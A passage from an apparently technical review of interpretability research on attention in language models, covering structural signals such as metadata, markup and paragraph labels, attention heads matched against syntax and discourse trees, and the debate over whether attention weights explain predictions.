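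The format result bears most directly on document structure, and it is negative. It covers only one layer and five particular tokens, so the model may still distinguish formats elsewhere. The positive result for quality also has more than one possible explanation. Text written to be good or bad probably also differs in vocabulary and sentence length, and either difference could change the weights. More informative words in a document could also draw attention away from the meta tokens without the model classifying the document's quality. Measuring attention to the ordinary start-of-text token in the standard model would help, since a similar separation there would mean that the meta tokens had not created it.

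### Labels that group documents without describing them

A model can benefit from a label without learning what the label means. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, so every page from en.wikipedia.org began with the same string. The average score was 56.7, the same as with real domains. They concluded that the labels only need to show which documents belong together. They trained each model only once, but argue from a separate check that results should vary little between runs. Marking headings could likewise help a model just by setting them apart from paragraphs.

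Adding labels also makes the text longer. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, controlled for this in experiments on artificial sentences. Their grammar had five levels, with two possible sets of rules at each, and the metadata named the sets that had produced a sentence. When they withheld some or all of this information, they replaced it with uninformative filler tokens, so all models trained with the same number of added tokens and only the information in those tokens differed.

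The researchers then removed the metadata, gave each model the start of a sentence and checked whether it completed the sentence grammatically. Given five tokens, the model trained without metadata succeeded 81% of the time and the model trained with full metadata never did. Given 25 tokens, the rates were 82% and 83%. The difference between two models can therefore depend heavily on how much text they receive in the test. This is a reason for caution about StructFormer's attention result, which came from passages of unreported length.

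### Formatted text beside page images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding*, studied existing models that accept both images and text. They did not train the models, but changed how a document was presented to them. In one condition, the model received images of the relevant pages. In a second, it also received plain text that software had extracted from those pages. In the third, the extra text was in LaTeX, with commands that marked titles, tables and figures.

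The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, on two collections of questions about long documents.

| Input | MMLongBench | LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.389 | 0.197 |
| Images and plain text | 0.375 | 0.399 |
| Images and formatted text | 0.435 | 0.221 |
| Plain text only | 0.318 | 0.188 |
| Formatted text only | 0.267 | 0.155 |

On MMLongBench, adding formatted text to the images improved the model's answers, while adding plain text made them slightly worse. Liu and colleagues compared attention to the images in 370 cases. With images alone, the model spread its attention widely and attended considerably to the borders of the page. With formatted text added, it concentrated on paragraphs, tables and charts. They concluded that structured text produces "structured attention", and that this is the key to the better answers.

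Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. On LongDocURL, adding plain text to the images raised accuracy far more than adding formatted text did. Without images, formatted text did worse than plain text on both collections for all four models. If the markup itself made documents easier to understand, it should also have helped without images, when the model had no other record of the layout.

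The model under test also wrote the formatted text itself, after receiving the images and the plain text, with instructions to preserve as much of the layout and chart content as possible. It could therefore add information that the extraction software had missed, or leave out something useful. The formatted text's advantage when paired with images may come from this extra pass over the page, and its weakness when used alone may come from omissions. Separating these effects from that of the formatting would require comparing the LaTeX text with a copy that has only the commands deleted.

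The reported attention comparison also lacks a condition with images and plain text, which would show whether the formatting mattered. It compares images alone with images and formatted text, so it cannot separate the effect of formatting from the effect of adding any text. Any extra text takes attention from the image, which could partly explain the lower weights at the borders.

### A response to input and an effect of training

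Liu and colleagues used the same trained model throughout, so the differences show how that model responds to different inputs, but not how it came to respond that way. A model with no special training on structure would also produce different attention weights when the prompt changed, because it computes the weights afresh from each input.

Let A(M, x) be the average attention that model M gives to headings in text x. A prompt experiment measures A(M, x′) − A(M, x), where x′ is the same document with markup added. A training experiment measures A(M₁, x) − A(M₀, x), where M₁ trained with the structural signal and M₀ without it. To find out whether training changed the response to markup, a researcher needs all four values:

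[A(M₁, x′) − A(M₁, x)] − [A(M₀, x′) − A(M₀, x)]

Gao and colleagues ran an experiment of this form but measured test scores instead of attention. They invented a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and placed it before the questions. The standard model's average score rose from 55.7 to 55.8, and the average for the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The second gain is 0.4 points larger, which is an estimate of how much training with addresses changed the response to an address. This difference is small and comes from one model of each kind, but the design can separate the two effects.

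### Markup in tables and headings

Tables allow a cleaner change of markup, because a program can convert one from Markdown to HTML without changing the contents of its cells. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 questions about tables in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*. HTML spread the models' attention more evenly over the table (measured as higher entropy), but accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.15% with Markdown and 61.35% with HTML, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.95% and 57.95%.

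Wang and colleagues suggest that HTML's wordy tags spread attention over more tokens. That alone can raise entropy, since perfectly even attention over n tokens has an entropy of ln n, which is 6.2 for 500 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. A more scattered attention map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands the table less well.

The same study compared general models with variants that had further training on tables. The variants gave more attention to tables, and one, Table-R1-7B, answered 69.75% of the Markdown questions correctly, compared with 62.15% for Qwen2.5-7B. The extra training also included new questions and practice in answering them, so these differences may not come from learning table structure. Asking a model to reason step by step also increased its attention to the table over the course of an answer, without any training. In some table-trained models, attention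 sinks received less attention, which left more for other tokens.

In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) changed headings in the input and measured how well five models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, predicted the text that followed. Deleting a heading made the following prose harder to predict, but replacing its Markdown notation with a bare line made no difference. The models evidently relied on the line itself, not the "##" in front of it. A chapter title also contains words about the chapter, so deleting it could remove useful vocabulary even if a model does not treat the line as a boundary. If a similar model gave high attention weights to "##", those weights would be as poor a guide to the useful part of a heading as the weights on "https://" were for addresses.

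### Base rates for groups of tokens

An attention share is hard to interpret without a base rate, the share a group of tokens would receive if every token had equal weight. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) provides one for a model of computer code. The model receives a program and a graph of its data flow, which records where each variable gets its value. In the line v = max_value − min_value, for instance, v gets its value from the other two variables. Each variable in the graph appears as an extra token, or node, after the code.

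Guo and colleagues measured attention from the classification token, whose vector the model uses to match programs with search queries. This token can attend to every other token, so the attention mask favours neither nodes nor code tokens. The last column of the table gives the average weight of a node divided by the average weight of a code token, calculated from the published shares.

| Language | Nodes' share of tokens | Nodes' share of attention | Weight of a node relative to a code token |
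|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 9.9% | 17.7% | 1.96 |
| JavaScript | 5.4% | 10.3% | 2.01 |
| Python | 19.4% | 32.3% | 1.98 |

An average node receives about twice the weight of an average code token in all three languages. The raw shares differ because Python programs have more nodes, so without the base rate, nodes would seem most important in Python and least important in JavaScript. The researchers wrote that the model attends more to nodes than to code tokens. This is true per token, but the code receives most of the total attention.

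Equal weight is only a rough baseline. Code tokens include brackets and punctuation, while every node is a variable, so part of the preference for nodes may be a preference for variables in general. It would be fairer to compare attention to the nodes with attention to the same variable names in the code.

Guo and colleagues also report that removing data flow lowered the code search score from 71.3 to 69.3. Their scores for the version without data flow are identical in all six languages to those of CodeBERT, the model GraphCodeBERT's training started from. If that version is CodeBERT itself, then GraphCodeBERT had 200,000 more training steps as well as data flow, and the extra training may explain some of the gain.

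Attention usually depends on how far apart two tokens are, so comparisons also need a base rate for distance. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) uses a measure called lift, which is the weight on a token divided by the head's average weight at the same distance, excluding sinks. A lift of 1 means no preference. In Mistral-7B, commas, articles and line breaks at least 65 tokens back received about a sixth of the non-sink attention, but the analysis found no way that the model used them. Line breaks surround headings, so an average over a heading and its surroundings could include a lot of this kind of attention.

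### True and random paragraph labels

A stricter comparison is to train a second model with an incorrect structural signal. In *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, Xiang (2026) supplied structure through the position encoding, giving each token separate numbers for its paragraph, sentence and place in the sentence. One set of models trained with the true paragraph numbers, and another with random numbers that changed at every step but marked boundaries equally often. Both versions had the same number of parameters and were trained with three seeds on each of three text collections. The models were small, with eight layers, and trained for only 5,000 steps.

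Xiang compared tokens the same distance apart and measured how much less attention passes between them when their paragraph numbers differ than when they match. The table shows the values at the lowest point of a fitted curve, converted from the published logarithms into approximate percentages.

| Text collection | Reduction with true labels | Reduction with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 54% | 21% |
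| WikiText-2 | 38% | 20% |
| OpenWebText | 26% | 28% |

Random labels also reduced attention across the boundaries they marked, although they contained no information about paragraphs. If Xiang had compared true labels only with no labels, the whole reduction would have seemed to come from paragraph structure. True labels reduced attention clearly more than random labels in code and WikiText-2, but Xiang detected no further reduction in OpenWebText.

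Xiang then changed the paragraph numbers given to the trained models while keeping every word the same. A false break in the middle of a real paragraph shifted attention 1.06 to 1.52 times as much as an average real boundary did. This is good evidence that the numbers affect attention. But attention shifted with the numbers even where the text had no paragraph break, so the attention pattern does not show that the models could identify paragraphs from the text alone.

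An early version of the analysis gave the wrong sign for WikiText-2. Xiang had grouped token pairs into broad distance ranges. Within the widest range, pairs from neighbouring paragraphs were 184.5 tokens apart on average, compared with 167.0 for pairs in the same paragraph. The grouped figures showed more attention across paragraph boundaries than within paragraphs, although there was less at every distance from 1 to 256 tokens.

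## Matching attention heads to annotated structure

Xiang's models received paragraph labels in their input. Researchers can also look for learned structure by taking a single model given no such labels and comparing its attention with structure that people have marked in the text. They turn each head's weights into links between words or passages, then count how many links agree with the annotation. This method needs no second model, and unlike an average weight, it can show whether attention connects the right pairs.

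### Links between words

The method arose in the study of syntax. In a dependency analysis, every word in a sentence except one has a parent. In "raised the prices", the parent of "the" is "prices" and the parent of "prices" is "raised". In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used newspaper text annotated this way to test all 144 heads of the smaller BERT. For each word, they treated the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. They excluded the special tokens that BERT adds to a text, which draw much of its attention.

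Many of these relations can be guessed from position alone, since a determiner such as "the" often comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word a set number of places away. For each relation, they used the offset that worked best.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object to verb | "prices" to "raised" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
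| Determiner to noun | "the" to "prices" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Subject to verb | "prices" to "rose" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifier to noun | "stock" to "market" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Particle to verb | "up" to "gave" | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| All relations | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The particle head has the highest accuracy, but always choosing the word to the left is right 91.4% of the time. The direct-object head is more informative because it beats its baseline by nearly 47 points. The noun-modifier head does no better than always choosing the word at a fixed distance. No single head handles syntax as a whole.

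One head also did fairly well at linking mentions of the same person or thing, which tend to be further apart. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple system of hand-written rules.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, added a second baseline, an untrained BERT with random weights. For adjectives and their nouns, the best head in the larger trained BERT scored 84.0%, the fixed offset 78.7% and the best head in the untrained model 11.1%. Comparing only with the untrained model would have shown a gain of 73 points instead of 5. They also built a complete tree for each sentence from each head's weights. These trees were only slightly better than a chain of neighbouring words, even though the researchers had told the tree-building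 program which word to start from.

In GPT-2, an early next-word model, one attention head matched annotated syntax in a way that needs no knowledge of syntax. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured the share of each head's attention that connects words in a dependency relation. They excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of the total. The head with the highest share, 42%, almost always attended to the previous token, whatever the words were. Neighbouring tokens in their texts have a 42% chance of being in a dependency relation, so the head's score is what attending to the previous token would predict.

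Position is an even stronger guide to sections. In most documents, a paragraph belongs to the nearest heading above it, so a program that always picks that heading would be right every time, and no attention head could do better. Nested headings make a better test. If a section has three subsections, picking the previous heading as each subsection's parent is right for the first and wrong for the other two. A head that linked all three to the section heading would have to be using something besides order, such as numbering or wording.

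### Rhetorical trees for whole documents

Most work on whole documents concerns rhetorical structure, for which annotated collections exist. Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021), in *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, built rhetorical trees from the attention of models trained to summarise. They found that information about this structure was typically in a single head. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, extended the method to BERT and BART. From BART, they used only the 192 heads in the part that reads text, not those in the part that writes it.

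Both models accept a limited number of tokens, 512 in BERT's case. Huber and Carenini moved a window of that length through each document one token at a time and averaged the attention weights wherever windows overlapped. They then averaged the weights between every pair of clause-like units, in both directions, to get one number per pair. They used standard algorithms to build two trees for each head from these numbers. One tree groups neighbouring units into larger and larger passages, and the other links each unit to a parent.

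These algorithms return a tree for any set of weights, including random ones, so the test is how well the tree agrees with the annotators' tree. The table gives agreement scores, out of 100, on 38 newspaper articles and on 20 documents from GUM, a more varied collection. The simple rule for groupings nests everything to the right, and the simple rule for links attaches each unit to the one before it.

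| Source of the tree | Groupings, news | Links, news | Groupings, GUM | Links, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best BERT head | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| Best BART head | 39.1 | 41.7 | 31.8 | 41.8 |
| Best head of an untrained BERT | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| Simple rule | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Parser trained on annotated trees | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

The evidence that these heads reflect rhetorical structure is reasonably good for groupings and thin for links. Huber and Carenini concluded that the trees beat simple baselines by a wide margin, but the size of the margin depends on the baseline. For groupings, BERT leads the simple rule by 26.4 points on the news articles. An untrained BERT also beats that rule easily, so it is the stronger baseline, and BERT leads it by 10.2 points. For links, the simple rule is the stronger baseline. BERT leads it by 4.9 points on news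 and 3.5 on GUM, while BART leads it by 0.1 on GUM. Huber and Carenini also found that the models' link trees resembled the simple chain more than they resembled the annotators' trees, which they acknowledged as a possible weakness.

Huber and Carenini next tested versions of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment or inference, and versions of BART fine-tuned for summarising or question answering. The best scores changed by at most 3.5 points. The best head was not always the same, but the high-scoring heads came from the same small group, and a given head tended to produce similar trees in every version. They took this as a sign that the structural information is general and does not have to be learned again for each task.

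However, every version of BERT in this comparison started from the same trained weights, so the result shows only that further training left these heads largely intact. There is no obvious reason why a BERT trained from different random weights would have its best heads in the same places. A researcher with two separately trained models cannot assume that the third head of layer 8, for example, has the same role in both.

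### Dialogue

*Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (Li, Huber and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to chats between players of an online game. Attaching each unit to the previous one is a strong baseline here, with an F1 score of 56.8, compared with 73.8 for the best parser trained on annotated dialogues.

To pick a good head without using annotations, Li and colleagues ranked heads by the average attention weight on the links of the tree built from each one, reasoning that a good head would give those links high weight. They also tried picking the head that was most accurate on a few annotated dialogues. The table compares ordinary BART with a version they trained to put the shuffled lines of these chats back in order.

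| Method of choosing the head | BART | BART trained on reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support over all dialogues | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| Strongest support in each dialogue | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Best score on 50 annotated dialogues | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| Best score on the test dialogues themselves | 57.6 | 59.5 |

Without annotation, ordinary BART does slightly worse than the baseline. Even the best of its 192 heads, chosen using the test answers, gains only 0.8 points. However, the baseline can never find links between units that are not neighbours. With a head chosen on annotated dialogues, the reordering version found 20% of these distant links, and 44% of the distant links it proposed were correct. Performance on distant links is more relevant to the structure of a long text than the overall score, which depends mostly on the easy neighbouring links.

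### Attention constrained to form a tree

Some researchers have built the tree into the model itself. Liu and Lapata (2017), in *Learning Structured Text Representations*, trained a network to classify documents, for example to predict the star rating of a restaurant review. The network isn't a transformer, but it computes a raw score for every pair of sentences, and another for each sentence as the root, the one sentence with no parent. Instead of applying a softmax to each sentence's scores separately, it considers all possible trees. The attention weight on a link is the total probability of the trees that contain it:

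weight of link i → j = (sum of e^score over trees containing i → j) / (sum of e^score over all trees)

where a tree's score is the sum of the raw scores of its root and its links. Three sentences can form nine trees. If all raw scores are equal, each tree has a probability of 1/9, and since three of the nine contain any given link, its weight is 1/3. Ten sentences can form a billion trees, so the model uses a matrix calculation that gives the same answer without listing them.

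Adding this kind of attention both between words and between sentences raised accuracy on the restaurant reviews from 66.7% to 68.6%. On US Congress speeches, where the task is to predict the speaker's vote, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 76.5%. Liu and Lapata described the resulting trees as meaningful, although different from those of linguists. In one review, most of the links they inspected fitted the elaboration relation, where one sentence adds detail to another.

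Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, re-examined the model. They trained each version four times with different seeds, and added tasks on writing quality and sentence order that they expected to depend more on rhetorical structure. They also fixed a bug in the released code, which had masked the attention scores incorrectly in the tree calculation, and changed the model so that each sentence drew information from its children. The table shows the results of removing attention between sentences while keeping attention between words. The last column gives the share of "vacuous" trees, in which the root is a sentence at the very beginning or end of the document and all the others are attached directly to it.

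| Task | Accuracy with sentence attention | Accuracy without it | Vacuous trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of restaurant reviews | 68.2% | 68.1% | 73% |
| Votes in Congress | 77.8% | 81.4% | 38% |
| Writing quality | 82.7% | 82.8% | 42% |
| Writing quality, similar topics | 81.1% | 79.3% | 14% |
| Original or shuffled sentence order | 94.8% | 95.1% | 100% |

Attention between sentences helped on one of five tasks and hurt on the Congress speeches. The original study may have looked more favourable because results vary with the random seed. With Liu and Lapata's own code, accuracy on the speeches had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across four runs, slightly more than the 2.8-point gain they had reported from single runs.

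A vacuous tree shows which sentence the model relies on most, but not how the others relate to one another. Ferracane and colleagues found that words such as "star" and "rating" were unusually common in the root sentences of the reviews, as were "oppose" and "vote" in those of the speeches. Reviewers and politicians often state their opinion in the first or last lines, so the model apparently attended most to the sentence that revealed the answer. The bug fix and the design change do not explain the trees' shape, since the original code also produced vacuous trees for 68% of the reviews and 56% of the sentence-order texts.

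The researchers compared the learned trees with trees from an automatic rhetorical parser on the writing-quality task with similar topics, where the learned trees had the most structure. The learned trees had an average height of 4.0, compared with 25.1 for the parsed trees, and 93% of their sentences had no children, compared with 57% in the parsed trees. The parser's mistakes are unlikely to explain differences this large.

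Ferracane and colleagues made the trees deeper by removing a layer that mixed information between sentences and letting information pass up through four levels of the tree. The average height rose to 9.6, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 81.7%. Since the model can classify articles about equally well with very different trees, its accuracy is not evidence that either kind of tree is right.

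Their study did not test some of the original claims, including those about film reviews in English and Czech. It also examined a model that learned its trees from document labels, and predicting those labels may not require much structure. Li and colleagues later applied the same kind of measurements to their dialogue trees and found no vacuous ones, although the trees were taller and thinner than the annotators'.

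### Choosing the best of many heads

When a study reports only the best head, that head's match with a relation may be due to chance. Suppose none of BERT's 144 heads has any connection with the relation, and a researcher tests each one at the usual 5% level. About seven will pass by chance (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9%. Testing several relations adds more false matches.

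Many early studies did not test significance. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The heads hypothesis* that researchers had classified heads by average scores, with thresholds that differed between studies and even between kinds of head. Their score divides a head's average weight on the relevant tokens by its average weight on all tokens. They found that a few unusual sentences could inflate the average of this score. If a head scores 1.5 on nine sentences and 25 on a tenth, its average is 3.85, so it would pass a threshold of 3 even though only one sentence scores above 3.

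Pande and colleagues therefore required the average to be significantly above the threshold at the 5% level. This makes it less likely that a few odd sentences will produce a match, but testing many heads at 5% each still allows some to match by chance. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) uses a Bonferroni correction to address this, dividing the 5% by the number of tests. It tested all 144 heads of BERT, so each head had to pass at about 0.035%.

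A stricter test reduces false matches, but the best head's score is still likely to be too high, because luck probably contributed to its ranking first. Huber and Carenini picked their best heads on the same documents they used to report the scores. Their untrained BERT gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On the news articles, its median head scored 10.3 for links and its best head 13.3, a difference of 3 points. In the trained BERT, the median was 17.4 and the best 45.3, a gap too large for selection to explain. But selection could explain a good part of the best head's 4.9-point lead over the simple chain. The comparison is only approximate, because the heads of an untrained model may also differ in ways that would persist on new documents.

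The cleanest remedy is to choose the head on one set of documents and score it on another. In Li and colleagues' results for ordinary BART, choosing the head on the test dialogues instead of on 50 separate ones raised the score by just 0.2 points. However, choosing from too few documents can lead to a poor head. On the dialogues whose annotation forms a simple tree, heads chosen from ten examples averaged 54.6, well below the baseline of 62.0, while heads chosen from 50 averaged 64.8.

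Recent work separates head selection from evaluation more strictly. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes attention measurements that never use the same trial to select heads and to evaluate them. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by attention, then disabled the top 32 one at a time on a separate set of prompts and kept eight. On 256 further prompts, disabling those eight weakened the model's preference for the right answer much more than disabling comparable heads from the same layers did. *ObserverBench* included the eight because of this result, not their attention ranking.

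### Whether a matching head affects the output

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks some structure, because the information may be spread over several heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads together with word vectors. It found the right parent for 77% of words, compared with 34.5% for the best single head. The same classifier scored 30% with attention from a largely untrained BERT, so most of the improvement came from what BERT had learned.

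A high score leaves open whether the head contributes to the model's handling of grammar. Clark and colleagues considered it an important finding if a head had learned a grammatical relation, even if the model did not always use that head for a given task. That is a reasonable position about what a model has learned. The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) goes further and cites such heads, along with other findings, as evidence that language models process syntax in a nearly discrete way.

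*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested this for four heads in GPT-2 that reliably attend from verbs to their subjects. Earlier researchers had identified the heads by showing they beat a fixed-offset baseline by at least 10%. The study used sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", where "amused" would fit the woman and "dusty" would fit the window. At the verb, it forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

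Timkey and Linzen scored the model's preference from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the model continues as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 means it continues as if the wrong noun were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The heads had some influence, but the model still favoured the true subject, so it must also have got the information from elsewhere. They suggest that the heads may be redundant or left over from an earlier stage of training when the heads mattered more.

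The comparison with other heads was inconclusive. Timkey and Linzen repeated the intervention on random sets of four heads and resampled the results 100,000 times. The random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads on the choice between the two words in 12.3% of the samples, which did not meet the 5% significance level they had set. For the effect on all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which did. They used only 48 sentences with one construction and a small model, so heads that match other relations, or heads in larger models, may matter more.

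## The dispute over attention as an explanation of predictions

Timkey and Linzen's experiment bears on a dispute that began in 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's individual predictions. Critics argued that when a model labels a film review negative and gives the word "waste" a high weight, for example, the weight does not justify the conclusion that this word produced the label.

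Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, which transformers have largely replaced, so the experiments are now partly of historical interest. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The usual version in these studies, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a classifier receives the weighted sum. Each text therefore has one set of weights, whereas a transformer has a separate set for every token in every head.

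### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) named two properties they would expect if attention weights explained predictions faithfully. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both on ten datasets for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

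For the agreement test, they used two other measures. The gradient measures how much the prediction responds to a slight change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out removes the word altogether and records how far the prediction moves. Jain and Wallace then calculated Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words and checks whether two measures rank them in the same order:

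τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. If there are no ties, 0.4 means the measures order 70% of pairs the same way. The table gives average values for some of the datasets. Where a task has two classes, the figures are for one of them. The "averaging" model processes each word separately before the attention layer, so its vectors contain no information from neighbouring words.

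| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer caused the weak agreement. Each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, but a heat map shows that state's weight as if it belonged to one word. Agreement was much higher for the averaging model, which supports their suspicion. Transformers have the same problem. In BERT, for example, tokens exchange information in each of 12 layers.

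Jain and Wallace admitted that how strongly attention should correlate with gradients or leave-one-out is a matter of judgement, and they did not treat either measure as the truth. A long text also contains many irrelevant words, whose order is mostly noise and may lower τ. They replied that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, those two measures agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by over 0.2. But attention might still have picked out the few most important words correctly, which τ over all words would not show.

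### Different weights with the same prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model's hidden states and replaced only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights 100 times per text and found many cases where the prediction barely changed, even when one word originally had a very high weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

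In one negative review, the model put much of its attention on "waste". The search found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so a heat map of either set of weights would be misleading.

Such alternatives exist because, in a two-class model of this kind, the weights affect the prediction only through the sum Σ αₜcₜ, where αₜ is the weight on word t and cₜ is the score the classifier would give that word's hidden state alone. If three words have scores of 3, 1 and −1, for example, weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a total of 1. The film reviews average 179 words. For a review of that length, requiring the weights to sum to 1 and the prediction to stay fixed leaves 177 independent ways to vary the weights, as long as none becomes negative.

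Jain and Wallace measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the originals was close to this maximum. The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the patient's record were near-certain evidence.

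### Removing the most heavily weighted items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They asked only whether the attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, not how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

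In one study, researchers first removed single sentences in models whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the label. The top sentence could still have been relevant in those documents, because a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic.

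Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the model's label changed. A good ranking puts the items that drive the decision first, so the label changes early. They compared the attention ranking with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much a small change in each attention weight affects the decision. Attention often did better than the random order but worse than the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

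For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their label until nearly every item had been removed. The label changed sooner in models that mixed each word only with its two neighbours on each side, and sooner still in models without mixing. In these last models, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging model. Both studies suggest that attention weights are most informative when each vector still represents a single word.

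Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper, "Attention is not Explanation." They studied only text classification and only the last attention layer, and they noted that the multi-headed attention of transformers might behave differently.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the agreement test convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights does not make the original set false or meaningless. Several explanations can coexist if each only has to be plausible, but they agreed that very different weights for the same prediction are a problem if an explanation has to establish how the model connects inputs to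 outputs.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace had obtained the alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights using parameters that are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce all of these weights. They had themselves noted that the alternative weights might be unlikely given the parameters of the model's attention layer.

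Wiegreffe and Pinter added that judging how unusual an alternative set of attention weights is requires knowing whether attention matters for the task and how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. To check whether attention matters, they trained models whose attention weights were all equal. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
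| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention barely helped on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news collections from their later tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The hockey and baseball task also produced the weakest correlation in Jain and Wallace's agreement test, 0.08. At least some of the evidence against attention as an explanation therefore came from a task on which the model did almost as well without learned attention.

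To measure ordinary variation, they trained the same model with eight random seeds. On SST, the attention weights were similar from one seed to the next. On the diabetes task, the weights for patients without diabetes differed widely between seeds. This makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients less surprising.

### Weights from a trained adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for alternative weights in a way that met their own objection. They trained a second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's:

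loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the adversary's attention differ from the original model's. The adversary must produce its attention weights for every text from one set of learned parameters. On all four remaining tasks, its F1 score was within 0.01 of the original's, and the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.41 to 0.51. When λ was 0, so that the adversary only had to imitate the original's predictions, the divergence was 0.04 to 0.10. Real models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that Jain and Wallace's method had made this look considerably easier than it is.

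They also tested whether each set of weights contained useful information about the words. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, and trained it to make the same kind of prediction.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
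| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

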